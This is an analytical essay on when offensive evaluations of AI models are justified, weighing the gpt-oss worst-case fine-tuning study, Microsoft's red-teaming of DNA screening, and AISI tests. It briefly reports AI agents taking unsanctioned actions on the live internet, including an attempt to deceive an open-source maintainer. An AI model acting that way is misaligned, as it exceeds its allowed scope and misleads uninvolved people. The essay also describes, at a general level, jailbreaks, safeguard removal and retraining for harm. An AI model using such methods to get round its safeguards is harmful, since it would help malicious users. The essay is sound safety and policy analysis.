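# Justifications for offensive dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

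## What offensive evaluations do and why they need a justification

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or growing a pathogen. An evaluator can test the model in the form the public uses. In an offensive evaluation, the evaluator either removes the model's safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep a deployed model from helping with harm) or adds capability, so that the model performs as an attacker would want. Developers do this to their own models before release, and at least one government does it too. The purpose is protective, but the method makes a model more dangerous, and people who agree about the purpose disagree about how far evaluators may go.

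Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By that definition, the same model can be dangerous in a well-equipped laboratory and nearly useless to a novice with no materials, so an evaluator has to specify who the supposed attacker is and what they already have. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the tools they already had. Marginal risk is how much risk a model adds, given what is already available to an adversary.

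*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) objects to the term "dangerous capability" because most capabilities, such as programming, are dangerous only in some applications, and the term confuses a skill with one of its uses. This criticism of the term seems right, and it also helps explain why evaluators use tests that resemble attacks. If the danger lies in the application, a test of general programming skill will not detect it.

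Offensive evaluations don't test whether a model would do harm of its own accord, which alignment evaluations cover. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous, because it also obeys malicious users.

### Who runs the tests, and why they push so hard

Developers run most of the deeply invasive work on their own models because their staff know how the models work and have deeper access to them than an outside connection allows. For these reasons, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) held that nothing could replace a developer's internal evaluations, though it also called for work by outside researchers and independent auditors. Outside groups now include the independent evaluators METR (formerly ARC Evals) and Apollo Research, and SecureBio, a non-profit that runs biology tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has evaluated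 frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) lists automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials as the main methods for evaluating chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse. An automated assessment may be a multiple-choice test or a long task that the model carries out alone. In red-teaming for misuse, testers act as malicious users to find out what harm a system can be made to assist. In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. These methods measure different things, and evaluators sometimes treat the results of one as if they came from another. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon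 as harmful content appears and rarely comparing the result with what a motivated person could have found by web search. A red team can therefore show that a model will produce harmful content without showing that it gives anyone more help than a web search would.

Evaluators have reason to use offensive methods because a model's failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence than a success. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks it or that nobody tried hard enough to draw it out, and the result alone doesn't show which. Yet developers want to rely on the failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, describes an "inability safety case", an argument that a model is safe to deploy because it performs poorly on tasks closely tied to severe harm.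 Such an argument is only as good as the elicitation behind it, which is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or further training.

There is no settled answer to how much elicitation is enough. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that the worst behaviour a test uncovers is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy to the same effect. That developer commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools). It also commits to matching its effort to the access attackers will have, for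 instance by training the model further if the weights will be public, and to treating the result as a lower bound even then. Shah and colleagues aim for roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concede that there is "no clear boundary" because some further way of improving the score always exists, which means an evaluator who follows this reasoning always has a reason to do more.

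### Degrees of intervention

The steps run roughly from the least intrusive to the most, though a single evaluation often combines several of them.

The mildest kind of offensive evaluation is to ask the released model questions and score its answers. This shows the evaluator what an ordinary user would get, which may be very little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. That score reflects the model's refusal training and doesn't measure its knowledge of biology. The evaluation produces little beyond the questions and marked answers, but even these carry some risk because someone else could train a model on them.

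Next, the evaluator can try a "jailbreak", wording requests so that the model answers what it was trained to refuse. This shows how well the safeguards hold and some of the capabilities behind them. It also produces a working attack, which quite possibly anyone with an account could use. Casper and colleagues report that one competition produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 deployed systems. A company that hosts its own model can try to block an attack once it knows about it. An open-weight model's parameters are published for anyone to run and retrain, so no one can recall the model, and a later fix doesn't change the copies already downloaded.

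An evaluator with the developer's cooperation can avoid that contest by having the safeguards switched off. The developer may disable the filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, or supply a helpful-only model, a version trained or altered so that it does not refuse harmful requests. Either way, refusals no longer hide the model's capabilities from the evaluator, which is why Shah and colleagues want tests that aim at an upper bound on risk to use models whose abilities no mitigation suppresses. The developer can turn a filter back on after the test, but a helpful-only model remains as a file of parameters that an insider could misuse or a thief could copy, and it lacks the protections built into the commercial version.

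Giving a model tools and internet access changes what it can do, whereas the earlier steps changed only what it would agree to say. Shah and colleagues cite a team that improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times by letting the model use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. Evaluators often run such tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people can practise and measure attacks. Because the resulting system can act, it can do damage without anyone stealing or leaking anything. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a July test for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI described the configuration as common practice in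 the field.

Anyone who holds a model's parameters can also retrain it to comply. The result resembles the helpful-only model that a developer might supply, but the evaluator also learns how easily an outsider could do the same and whether retraining makes the model less capable. This matters most for open-weight models and for models whose parameters someone might steal. Retraining leaves the evaluator with a new set of parameters and a procedure known to work. With the partial exception of tools, the methods described so far mostly uncover abilities that the model gained in its original training.

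Training a model to be better at a harmful task adds capability rather than uncovering what the model can already do. In malicious fine-tuning, in the strict sense, the evaluator trains a model further to make it as capable as possible in a harmful domain. Wallace and colleagues did this to gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release the altered weights. The evaluator learns how capable a skilled and well-funded adversary could make the model. If the training works, it produces a model more dangerous than the developer's own product would be with all its refusals removed. It also leaves behind a collection of training data chosen for the purpose and people who know how the training was done.

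In the most extreme evaluations, the evaluator has the model produce a new harmful design and may also have people build it, which is the only way to know for certain whether it works. Musheno recounts a benign case from August 2026 that shows the appeal of this approach. Researchers used models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that were viable. If the target had been a human pathogen, the same experiment would have left 16 new pathogens and their sequences in storage. Shah and colleagues treat this step as ethically off-limits for biological weapons, so an evaluator cannot find out whether an amateur with an AI system could really build one and has to use a proxy task instead. A proxy task is a harmless task chosen because success at it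 indicates success at a harmful one.

Some leftovers from an evaluation are also harder to get rid of than others. An evaluator can delete a file of parameters, provided nobody has copied it, but can't make people forget that something can be done.

### The warning of 2023

That last worry is an old one by the field's standards. Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, mainly argued that developers should run dangerous-capability evaluations. But they included a section on the hazards of doing so, and the first hazard it lists is that the field might spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development by testing for them.

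Offensive evaluations can create information hazards, meaning true information whose spread can enable harm. A published finding that a model has some new offensive ability could prompt investment in weapons programmes, much as the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was supposedly that it was possible. Test datasets can be hazardous because others can train models on them. Elicitation techniques can be too, especially if finding them took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation. The trained models themselves can also be hazardous, even when their developers intend them only as objects of safety research.

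For trained models, the paper makes a distinction that later discussion keeps returning to. It separates work that uses off-the-shelf methods, such as standard fine-tuning of an existing model, from work in which producing the dangerous capability would count as "a research contribution in its own right", for instance because an academic conference might accept it. The paper calls the second kind arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, in which experiments are expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent and are done to understand or prepare for it. The paper does not rule out such work, but says it may require very high security and a demanding risk assessment, especially if the resulting model is highly capable and general-purpose.

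The line has a sensible rationale. If standard methods suffice, an adversary could use them too, so the evaluator gives away little by using them first. If the job needs original research, the evaluator may be doing the adversary's hardest work. But the line is based on novelty rather than danger, and routine methods applied to a very capable model could produce something far worse than ingenious methods applied to a weak one. The line also moves as new research methods become standard, and it depends on who the evaluator is. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods, which were standard for them but unavailable to nearly everyone else.

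The 2023 paper lists bringing latent capabilities to the surface, "for example, by prompt engineering or fine-tuning", among the desirable qualities of an evaluation. But fine-tuning is also a possible route to what the paper warns about, because it could give a model a harmful ability it did not have before. When a model improves at a harmful task during a training run, it may not be obvious whether it is acquiring an ability or showing one it already had.

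Later documents keep the distinction without making it much sharper. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, as opposed to merely testing them, could be sensitive to share. A year later, its successor by Casper and colleagues listed among the field's research priorities deliberately retraining open-weight models for harm, as a test before their release. A broad international group now wanted more of an activity that Shevlane and colleagues had approached with great caution.

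### The moral question

An evaluator knowingly creates a means of harm, or exposes a hidden one, in order to learn something, and other people bear part of the risk. When is the evaluator justified in doing this?

Each part of that description affects how easily an evaluation can be justified. Exposing an ability that a released model already has is easier to defend than creating one, because the danger already existed. The intended benefit is knowledge, which protects people only if someone acts on it, for example by withholding a model or repairing a safeguard. The people at risk usually have no say in the evaluation. The open-source maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive in AISI's July test, for instance, had never agreed to take part. Those at risk also don't always benefit as much as the evaluator does. When a developer tests its own model and finds the result reassuring, it also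 gains a reason to release a product.

Declining to test also carries risk. Shah and colleagues point out that if a developer deploys a model widely without serious elicitation, someone may later discover a technique that shows the safeguards were never sufficient, when the model is already in use. Both testing and not testing can therefore expose the public to danger, and people who compare the two risks disagree about the facts as well as the principles.

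There are four positions on whether offensive evaluations are justified. The first holds that a developer should build the most harmful version of its model before an adversary can, because it cannot otherwise judge what harm releasing the model would make possible. The second allows an evaluator to break a system in order to get it fixed, provided that the people able to fix it will receive the findings and use them. The third holds that nobody should create a grave danger merely to study it, since what a careful evaluator makes can escape, or a less careful person can copy it. The fourth holds that evaluators should measure the danger through harmless proxy tasks, which can teach them enough to make a decision without producing anything dangerous.

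## The case for building the worst version before an adversary does

The argument for building the most harmful version of a model starts from what other people will do with the model once they have it, and it applies most directly to open-weight models.

1. Some people who download an open-weight model will remove its safeguards, and a few will retrain it for harm.
2. A test of the released model, with its safeguards in place, therefore understates what those people could do.
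3. The developer cannot recall the model after publishing it, so it has to learn about the danger beforehand.
4. Nobody can find out what harmful retraining would make of a model except by retraining it.
5. So someone responsible should build the most harmful version that a realistic adversary could build, and test that version before the release.

Good evidence supports the claims about adversaries. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, but other teams have defeated even the best of these with several hundred steps of adversarial training. Thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

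Most users will never try this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many lack the skill or incentive, and that the danger comes from highly motivated malicious actors. The group is smaller still for the largest models. Running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. But one capable person is enough, because they can share the altered model with everyone else.

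The claim that an open-weight release is irreversible is close to plain fact. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not take back.

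*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that retraining is a problem for closed models too. It cites a 2024 demonstration in which the same attack worked on the open model Llama-2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The objection is correct, and if anything it extends the case for worst-case testing to every model that customers can retrain. But unlike a developer that has released its weights, a company hosting its own model can inspect what customers do and withdraw the service if it underestimated the danger.

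The most contestable step is the claim that retraining is necessary. People who favour harmless proxy tasks deny it, and a developer might estimate the effect of retraining from experience with earlier models. The argument also assumes that the developer is willing to act on a bad result. A company that intends to publish the model whatever it finds would be creating a danger for no benefit. Finally, the argument justifies matching only what a realistic adversary could achieve, a standard that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses.

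### Demonstrations for lawmakers

Another argument for building the worst version is that it could persuade lawmakers. They often act on a danger only after it has killed people, which would be far too late with an engineered pathogen. A contained demonstration might move them to act earlier, without anyone being harmed. Officials who watch a freely downloadable model lose its safeguards and then work competently through a dangerous problem learn something that is hard to learn from benchmark scores.

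Persuading people that a model could be dangerous is little reason on its own to train it to be better at harm, since removing its refusals would usually be enough to make the point. Demonstrations are also easy to exaggerate, because the presenter chooses the most striking run and the audience can't tell how much of the result is uplift. An honest demonstration would need a control group or some other comparison, which would make it slower, duller and more like an ordinary evaluation.

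The more vivid and public the demonstration, the more people learn that the dangerous capability can be built, which was the first worry that Shevlane and colleagues raised in 2023. A closed briefing reduces that risk, but then outsiders cannot check what the officials saw. A sincere attempt to build the worst version may also end in reassurance, as OpenAI's did, which leaves an advocate who wanted to alarm lawmakers with little to show them.

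### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model on August 5, 2025. Wallace and colleagues published their study of the larger model's worst case the same day and later presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The imagined adversary is a person or group near the top of the realistic range, with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the outputs one wants), the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars. The adversary lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The assumed lack of computing power seems slightly inconsistent with the budget. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would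 also cost a seven-figure sum at two dollars an hour, so the adversary seems to lack expertise more than money.

Wallace and colleagues then attacked the model in two ways. Anti-refusal training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to near zero without lowering its scores on a general science test. Capability training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks in a risky domain. One version practised biology tasks with a web browser, and another practised hacking challenges in a terminal.

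To judge how dangerous the altered models were in absolute terms, the researchers compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to fall below "High", a threshold in its Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks). In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To judge the marginal risk, or how much the altered models added to what anyone could already download, the researchers compared them with the open-weight rivals DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

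The biology tests included long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model must fix an error planted in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but its procedures come from scientists' own laboratory work and do not appear online. The paper by Wallace and colleagues shows most of its scores only in charts. The table below gives those scores in per cent, as transcribed in a third-party summary, and the last row adds OpenAI's baselines for human experts.

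| Model | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss without refusals | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with web browsing | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with extra biology training | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
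| o3 without refusals, with browsing | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The exact scores should be treated with some caution. On another test, which covers the tacit knowledge people gain from laboratory work, the summary puts o3 about a point ahead of the retrained gpt-oss, but the paper's text puts it a point behind.

The 0.0 in the first row, which came from refusals, is the best single piece of evidence for worst-case testing. Without refusals, the same model scored about three times as high as the experts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, provides tools for measuring this "safety gap" between a model with intact safeguards and the same model with them removed. A developer that tests only the released version has an incentive to add safeguards that produce a good score but that an attacker can remove, a risk that Casper and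 colleagues also raise.

The same table shows that most of the gap came from refusals. Removing them accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points on the long-form questions, and browsing and the extra biology training together added the other nine. On the two troubleshooting tests, which look harmless and which the released model answered, the most heavily trained version beat the released one by less than three points. Testing a helpful-only model would have revealed nearly everything that testing the worst version did.

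OpenAI had reason to take the more dangerous step even though the extra training added so little, because nobody could be sure of that result in advance and a release decision depended on it. Wallace and colleagues had not expected dramatic gains because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before release. Extra training might add more to a model whose developer had trained it less thoroughly.

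The study also tested a safeguard meant to survive retraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training had not included that cut. The two then did about equally well on biology, a result without which a developer might have counted the cut as protection.

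In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. The evaluators trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it finished three percentage points below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

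The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It failed mostly because it mismanaged its time, misused its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve its performance, and none added more than four points. They also estimated that an attacker who simply kept retrying would need 367 attempts to solve three-quarters of the professional challenges. That might be practical for a wealthy attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

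OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either domain. In the August 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They ended the conference version instead by saying they believe the net new harm from the release is limited.

### What the outside reviewers said

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. They received an early draft, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial on o4-mini. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent.

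Some of the changes affected the result. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model trailed experts most clearly. It also added a new test of that skill whose answers had not been published, and reported separately which failures came from refusals. It chose not to run every test with a more elaborate set-up, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little further gain. It also rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria for High, because no other test provided the same safety signal.

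METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and considered five of its six urgent ones implemented. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI first answered that it decided through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. This is a serious gap, because a reader who checks whether gpt-oss scored below o3 still doesn't know what score would have stopped the release.

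The review was narrow. OpenAI asked METR for recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also excluded adversaries richer than the one OpenAI had imagined, and accidents such as a biology start-up's heavily retraining the model for honest purposes and then publishing the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not alter its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

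### Whether the results supported the release

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the three rival open models, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimate what those rivals could do at their worst. This probably overstates the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, because if a heavily trained gpt-oss only roughly matches rivals that were not retrained, it would probably compare less well with rivals that had received the same training. The unequal treatment also leaves an important gap, since an adversary in August 2025 could choose among several open models, and nobody had published the worst case for any of the others.

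The claim that gpt-oss added little is also weakest on TroubleshootingBench, where the released and retrained versions scored 23.0 and 25.7 per cent. Both beat all three open rivals by a statistically significant margin, the best of which scored 18.4 per cent. This test was the least likely to reward answers memorised from the internet and the closest to the practical knowledge that a novice lacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability. Whether a lead of five to seven points is small depends on how scores translate into laboratory success, and the study has no evidence on that.

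Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another problem with comparing a new model to existing ones. If every developer shows only that its new model is slightly more capable than the last one released, a series of small increases can bring open models to a dangerous level. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The measure of absolute risk was o3, which is a questionable yardstick. OpenAI built it, tested it and decided, by criteria it has not published, that it was below the High threshold. It was also close to that threshold. METR notes that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, with ProtocolQA the exception. o3 also fell short on the newer TroubleshootingBench. The retrained gpt-oss was therefore mostly weaker than a model that stayed under the threshold largely because it was bad at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures.

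An open model also poses more danger than a closed one of equal capability, because OpenAI can block people who misuse o3 but not people who have downloaded gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues conclude from this that developers should set lower capability thresholds for concern for open releases. By that reasoning, a result below o3 might be acceptable for a hosted product but leave too little safety margin for an open release, which no one can reverse.

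### Why failing to find a capability proves little

It is harder to draw conclusions from what OpenAI failed to find than from what it found, since even a test that includes harmful retraining can miss a capability if the elicitation is poor.

How much reassurance a failed attempt gives depends on the quality of the attempt. Let *p* be the prior chance that a determined adversary could make the model dangerous, and let *q* be the chance that the developer's attempt would succeed if an adversary could. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that an adversary could still succeed after the developer fails is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). Suppose *p* is 20 per cent. If the attempt would find a real danger nine times in ten, failure lowers the chance to between 2 and 3 per cent. If it would find one only half the time, the chance falls to about 11 per cent, which may be far too high when the risk is a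 catastrophe. No one knows the value of *q* for gpt-oss.

OpenAI's attempt seems to have been a good one. The company used its best internal methods and tried several approaches to cybersecurity, all of which produced about the same result, which is more convincing than a single failure. The outside reviewers had also identified the skill most likely to change the conclusion, and the model still fell short after OpenAI trained it on more examples of that skill.

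But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. The software around the model was basic, and other researchers have improved results by having a model divide a job among helper agents. This matters most for the cybersecurity result, because the model failed there through poor organisation, which better software might compensate for without retraining. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, although many harmful abilities may depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

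Worst-case studies also leave some attacks untested. Casper and colleagues point out in their survey of open-weight risks that these studies concentrate on fine-tuning, although other changes, such as merging models, can also defeat safeguards. Fine-tuning results also vary greatly with the data and settings, and testing every combination would be too expensive. OpenAI says that it designed its test conditions to reveal the upper bound of the model's capabilities, but also that its cybersecurity results are likely "lower bounds" because better elicitation could raise them substantially. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. The second is accurate, and it applies to the biology results too.

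Adversaries also have more time. OpenAI had to finish its worst-case testing of gpt-oss before launch, but anyone who downloaded the model in August 2025 can apply any technique published since then or in the future. A pre-release test estimates the worst that people could do with the methods available at the time, so it doesn't cover the later methods to which an irreversible release exposes the public.

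Finally, the evaluators made the model deliberately dangerous but tested it mostly on harmless tasks. They describe most of their biology evaluations as benign proxies for the steps where an attacker would get stuck, so training the model harder would not have closed the gap between those proxies and real attacks. Worst-case testing is still useful, because if the retrained model had exceeded o3 by a wide margin, that would have been strong evidence against release. But the method is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, and the gpt-oss result was a finding of safety.

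### Whether other developers have followed

Few developers appear to have done anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, one from each developer. Only the gpt-oss documents reported tests of how the model behaves after tampering. The reports for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 did not mention any such tests.

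According to the survey, a developer may have run such a test without mentioning it in its technical report. Several of these models also came out before OpenAI set its example. The survey, published in March 2026, names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model for which its contributors knew of a published adversarial fine-tuning test before release. Its table stops at October 2025, so it doesn't show whether developers of later models have run such tests.

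Support for worst-case testing has grown faster than its reported use. Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 report is among the nine, has since joined Concordia AI in recommending worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before a frontier developer publishes its weights, because ordinary tests establish only a lower bound. The recommendation does not show that Z.AI has tested any of its own models this way.

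## The case for attacking a system in order to repair it

OpenAI built a more harmful version of gpt-oss to help it decide whether to release the ordinary one. In computer security, offensive work has a different justification. Someone breaks into a system so that its owner can fix the weakness that let them in.

Security testers usually work under four conditions. The owner of the system consents, which is the main difference between a tester and an intruder. Owner and tester agree in advance on a scope, which covers what the tester may attack, by what means, and when to stop. The tester then reports the findings privately to whoever can act on them and does not make them public in the meantime. Finally, somebody repairs the weakness. Consent and scope mostly protect the owner from the tester. Private disclosure and repair protect everyone else, because attackers can use a finding that leaks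 early, and a finding is of no use to anyone if nobody acts on it.

Agreeing on the scope of a test can involve more people than the system's owner. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to test companies that make DNA to order, using different kinds of customers and sequences of differing risk. EBRC, a research consortium, planned to consult the companies, law-enforcement agencies and national-security agencies. This seems wise, since police may be unable to tell a test order for a risky sequence from a real one.

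The argument that attacking a system helps to repair it covers only part of what offensive evaluators do. When a red team's prompts get past a model's refusals, the developer can strengthen the refusals or add a filter. But when the developer switches the safeguards off so that an evaluator can measure what the model can do, there is usually nothing to patch. The result can only inform decisions such as whether to release the model or whom to give access. AISI ran its July test this way, with the developers' cyber filters turned off.

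The gpt-oss study mostly informed a decision rather than a repair. It exposed one weak safeguard, the filtering of biology data, but nobody can now repair the copies people have downloaded. An evaluation that only informs a decision can still be justified, but the justification has to come from that decision, and calling the evaluation red-teaming doesn't strengthen it.

### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

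Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen each order against known sequences from toxins and pathogens. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) calls this screening a "critical control point", because a design on a computer harms nobody until someone turns it into physical material.

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether freely available AI tools for protein design could defeat the screening software. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and quite different chains can fold into much the same shape. The tools can therefore change a toxin's chain while roughly preserving its shape, and the new version may no longer resemble anything on the software's list.

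The researchers did not make any toxin. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they rewrote proteins of concern on a computer, translated the new versions into DNA code and ran the code through the screening software. They also used computer models to score the designs. The study therefore couldn't establish whether any of the rewritten toxins would work. This limitation matters less for repairing the software than for estimating the danger, because software that fails to recognise a likely toxin needs fixing even if that design turns out to be harmless.

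The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the first trial used ricin and that virtually all the potentially harmful sequences passed. The researchers had the owners' consent. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked with the chief executives and chief scientists of two large DNA providers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. When they brought the results to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised against distributing their paper.

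The researchers then followed a procedure that software companies use for a "zero-day", a weakness that defenders did not previously know about. For 10 months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to write and distribute patches for the screening software. Jake Beal, whose employer RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, helped the group decide early on whom they could safely tell. They agreed that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours could join, because telling them gave away very little. The researchers published in *Science* on October 2, 2025, after the patches were in wide use.

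Researchers had generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The screening software caught them inconsistently before it was repaired and flagged 97 per cent of the rewritten proteins afterwards, a figure that *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* takes from the *Science* paper.

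A 97 percent detection rate is a large improvement, but it applies to one set of designs, and a determined buyer would not necessarily fail 97 times in 100. A buyer who knew which designs had evaded detection would be much more likely to succeed. The detailed results were therefore more sensitive than the general discovery, which the researchers could announce fairly safely once the patches were in place.

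Before publishing, Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. The researchers settled on tiered access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. The tiers divide the data and code by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

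The arrangement also allows IBBIS to declassify material once the risk has fallen, and to hand the archive to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running. As far as Microsoft knows, *Science* is the first leading journal to endorse such a scheme for an information hazard. Critics must persuade a committee before they can check the central result, but that still seems better than trusting a result that nobody outside the project can examine.

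### How well the repair held

Members of the same team later tested their repair. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four patched tools could still recognise the rewritten proteins when an order contained only fragments of them. They cut the DNA code for each of 5,505 sequences into pieces of various lengths. Two tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many harmful sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

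The result is reassuring but limited. The team rewrote only proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught when whole, so the study shows little about the designs that had evaded the patches. Some team members also work for companies that make or use screening software. This is hard to avoid when a system's owners have to help repair it, but it means that the people who evaluated the repair also helped make it.

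The paper also identifies the tools by number rather than name, so a DNA company can't use it to choose the better product, even though the tools' performance on the shortest pieces that mattered varied considerably. Confidentiality protected the public before the repair, but afterwards it can also keep customers from learning that a product is weak.

The DNA study met the four conditions unusually well, partly because a handful of companies controlled the software, were willing to help, and could install a patch without asking their customers to do anything. There are also few AI developers, but their models' safeguards are harder to patch.

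### Testing the safeguards of AI models

AISI's red team applies the same approach to chatbots. The Indian Express describes a session in which four of the team's experts tried to get a chatbot, left unnamed for safety reasons, to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused when they asked directly but complied after a program sent it thousands of prompts. The team also broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. It passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

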